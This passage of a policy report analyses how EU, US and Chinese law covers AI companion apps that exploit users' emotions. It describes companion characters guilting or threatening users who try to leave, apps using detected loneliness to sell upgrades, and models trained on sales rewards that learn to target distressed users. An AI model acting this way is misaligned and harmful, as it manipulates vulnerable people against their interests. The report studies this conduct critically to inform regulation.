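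What the law forbids also depends on the user's age and health. The Commission gives the example of a system that simulates human emotions and encourages children to form unhealthy attachments. It also says that harm that might be acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. Older people have similar protection, but only if they are susceptible because of their age, so an 80-year-old who is lonely for the same reasons as a 45-year-old might not qualify. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so it could cover chronic depression but not a week of low mood.

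The ban therefore protects lasting traits such as age much better than the passing states that people reveal in conversation.

### Typed words and biometric data

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not mention biometric data. The European Commission interprets it as covering only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, to match the Act's definition of emotion recognition, but a court could disagree.

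The Commission considers an app to be using biometric data if it infers loneliness from the rhythm of a user's typing, but not if it infers it from the meaning of a message. Even when the app uses biometric data, the ban does not protect the user as a customer. For instance, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but this ban does not stop it from tracking callers' anger.

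The same definition limits the duty to tell people about emotion recognition. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required organisations that use these systems to inform everyone exposed to them. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a game could do this with a message before it starts, telling players that it records their faces to detect their emotions. The Act doesn't require the notice to include the reason for detecting emotions.

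Article 50(1) separately requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, and this does apply to text-based companions. But users of companion apps usually know they are talking to an AI, and the interviews about break-ups showed that a character's threats can frighten them anyway.

The table shows how the answers change with the user and the source of the emotional cue. The answers follow the Commission's interpretation, and in every case the app uses the cue to sell an upgrade.

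| Version of the app | Manipulation, 5(1)(a) | Vulnerable groups, 5(1)(b) | Work and education, 5(1)(f) | Notice of emotion recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult, typed words | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not required |
| Healthy adult, voice | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Does not apply | Does not apply | Required |
| Child of 15, typed words | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Banned if it exploits the child's age and significant harm is likely | Does not apply | Not required |
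| Employee, voice, in an employer's wellbeing app | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Does not apply | Banned | A notice would not make it legal |

Emotion recognition systems that are not banned count as "high-risk", which brings further duties such as risk management and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that language-based companions are not specifically in this category, but that companions may fall into it if their makers intend them to read emotions from voice or video calls. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains.

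### What data protection and consumer law add

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills part of the gap because it covers any information about an identifiable person. An inference that the man is lonely counts as personal data, whether it came from his voice or his words. The company needs a legal basis for using the inference, must tell him the purpose, and may not use more data than it needs. He can also object at any time to the use of his data for direct marketing. Health information, which clearly includes depression but may not include loneliness, has stronger protection, and using it often requires explicit consent.

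Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million, partly over its age checks (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). The GDPR is less useful once a user has agreed to personalised offers, because it mostly regulates how companies use data rather than what a character may say to make a sale.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Unlike the AI Act, it has no threshold of significant harm, so an authority could act over a €10 subscription. True statements can also count as misleading if a company presents them in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

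Under the directive, authorities deciding whether a practice is aggressive must consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. This fits a recent bereavement much better than the AI Act's list of groups. It is less clear whether one lonely Saturday is serious enough, or whether a company "knows" about a misfortune that only its software has detected. According to the Commission's 2021 guidance, the directive can also cover a decision to keep using a service. A reply that makes someone feel guilty for saying goodbye might therefore be illegal even if the person buys nothing.

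Other European laws help in narrower cases. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative interface designs on online platforms, but many chatbots do not legally count as platforms. The General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe, including for mental health, and authorities can use it against risks that fall short of significant harm. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI, so the main difficulty is catching the person responsible.

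### Amendments, enforcement and the code of practice

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. This law added two new bans to Article 5, effective 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). The bans cover child sexual abuse material and sexual and intimate images made without consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), but not emotional manipulation.

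Enforcement is spread across many national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the system highly fragmented, which matters for an app that operates in all 27 member states. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Anyone affected by a suspected violation can complain to a national authority, but people who don't realise an app has targeted them are unlikely to do so.

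The Act's bans also apply to companies that supply a model to others. The European Commission expects suppliers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against manipulation they can reasonably foresee, and to prohibit the banned uses in their contracts. Releasing a system as open source does not exempt it. Laboratory research on manipulation before a product's release is exempt, but tests in real-world conditions are not, so a company that tested two manipulative sales messages on its customers could not claim the research exemption.

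Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have additional duties, which became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). They can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

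This definition fits a propaganda campaign better than a companion app that sells subscriptions. It also mentions long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect, so a developer that follows the code should test for both. But a companion app can run on a smaller model to which none of these duties apply, and the code doesn't set rules for the app itself.

### A European proposal for children

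On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would regulate how chatbots form relationships with children. Companies would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The requirement would cover companion and general chatbots that minors can access. Companies would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are small, monitor them afterwards. Social networks and games could not switch on an embedded chatbot automatically or encourage minors to use it.

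The proposal improves on the AI Act because it treats a relationship as something that can become harmful over time. An AI companion might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed them and promise always to be there. None of those messages is clearly harmful, but together, over months, they could lead the child to rely on the companion instead of other people.

Roeingh points to several difficulties. A child who returns to a companion for comfort may be attached to it without being dependent on it, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A chatbot can feel like a friend simply because its developer trained it to be warm and agreeable, but the relevant article does not expressly cover training.

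The proposal's memory rule would generally bar chatbots from using what they had learned from a minor's earlier conversations, which would make it harder for a companion chatbot to exploit a child's fears. But without a record of a child's suicidal thoughts, a chatbot could miss the danger the next day, so the proposal makes an exception for safety. Companies would therefore still need to keep some of the most sensitive information and make sure it was used only for that purpose.

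The proposal would not protect a lonely 45-year-old. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on it before it becomes law.

### United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. States have passed laws on companion chatbots, and the FTC relies on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
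|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Requires companions to say they are AI if a user might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Known minors must get a reminder to take a break at least every three hours, and protection from sexual content. | In force since January 2026; annual reports to the state begin in July 2027 |
| New York's companion law | Requires companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a person, at the start and every three hours. | In force since November 2025; the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
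| FTC study of companion chatbots | Orders seven companies, including Character.ai's owner, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test for harm to children and make money from engagement. | Orders issued in September 2025 |
| FTC investigation of AI developers | Examines possible consumer protection violations by Anthropic and OpenAI. | Subpoenas confirmed in October 2026 |
| GUARD Act, a Senate bill | Would ban companions for minors and require age checks. | Introduced in October 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless enacted |

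California lets people injured by violations of SB 243 sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Mills points out that they don't have to wait for a regulator to act. Mills also says Connecticut's SB 5 further limits what companion apps can do.

California and New York both require companies to respond to the most dangerous emotional cues, but neither law prohibits a company from using loneliness to sell something. The app in the example could comply with both. An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people using a companion, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

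The reminders are also poorly timed to counter the tactics researchers have measured. A manipulative reply to a goodbye takes effect within a minute or two, so a notice every three hours would rarely appear in time.

The FTC could act against more of this behaviour. A practice is unfair under federal law if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness, a small harm to many people can count as substantial, so 100,000 lonely customers paying for an upgrade could support a case even if none of them lost much. But emotional harm alone doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair under that policy, so the FTC would find it easier to bring a case about the subscription fees than about months of dependence.

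It is not yet clear whether the FTC's current investigation will deal with emotional manipulation. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Those could include records of how the companies treat distressed users, but the subpoenas do not mean the agency has found that anyone broke the law.

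### China

China's rules cover AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. Five government agencies adopted the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, after a public consultation that closed in January, according to Digital Policy Alert. The rules took effect on 15 July. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security and the protection of individuals among their aims. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) notes that officials also wanted to address users' emotional dependence.

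Companies in China must carry out a safety assessment and report it to the provincial internet regulator before launching an AI companion or emotional interaction service. They must do so again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that companies can also be liable for breaking the rules. Latham & Watkins adds that separate rules from March 2026 require expert review of certain high-risk AI work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health.

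The agencies' December 2025 draft regulated the conversation itself more closely than European or American law does. It barred companies from using "emotional traps" to push people into unreasonable decisions and from making dependence a design goal. It required an easy way to leave a conversation and a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also required companies to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to step in when either became extreme.

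A ban on emotional traps would fit the lonely man's case well, however the app had detected his loneliness. But the duty to assess emotions requires companies to monitor how people feel in their private conversations, in a country where the state has extensive access to company data. Filing an assessment with the regulator before launch may expose a dangerous design, but it also gives the government more control over what a companion may talk about.

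### Whether the rules should be stricter

The best argument for stricter rules is that the AI Act leaves out common forms of vulnerability, such as loneliness and bereavement. Nearly everyone will be lonely or bereaved at some point, and a company can now detect this from an ordinary conversation. Companies also have little reason to give up a profitable tactic if doing so puts them at a disadvantage to competitors that keep using it. A rule that applied to all of them would remove that disadvantage.

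An opponent could argue that Europe needs better enforcement more than new law, since the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers much of this behaviour. That argument is good for the €10 upgrade but less convincing for an app that leaves someone more isolated without earning anything from the particular conversation, because consumer law mainly concerns people's decisions as customers.

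Stricter rules could also take away something that helps people. AI companions can relieve loneliness in the short term, and a purpose-built chatbot reduced symptoms of depression in a trial. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a bill to restrict companions for children, because he thought its broad limits might amount to a complete ban for minors. A company might also protect itself from a large fine by making its chatbot answer any mention of sadness with a helpline number, which would give the user little comfort.

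Extending the EU's definition of emotion recognition to typed words would be a blunt solution. Any chatbot that responds kindly to bad news has in some sense inferred an emotion from text. If that made it high-risk, the same duties would apply to an app that exploits grief and to an assistant that offers condolences. Notices would appear on almost every chatbot, and people would probably stop reading them.

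Manipulation is hard to prove under any law that depends on its effects. The persuasion experiments measured average effects on groups, so they are weak evidence about any one person. A court with only a transcript would struggle to tell whether the man bought the upgrade because the character pressured him or because he enjoyed the conversations.

Legislators could avoid much of this problem by regulating what companies do with emotional information. For instance, a law could forbid companies from using signs of distress to decide whom to sell to, what to offer or how to respond when a user says goodbye. A regulator could then look for violations in a company's instructions, targeting data and product tests, without proving what any user would otherwise have decided.

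Such a rule would be easiest to enforce against a company that labels its users as lonely, and harder to enforce against one that rewards a model for sales and lets it learn whom to target, as models did in the training experiments. In the second case, the authority would have to test whether the product treats distressed users differently. The law would also need exceptions, because a complete ban would stop an app from offering cheap counselling to someone who had just described a bereavement.
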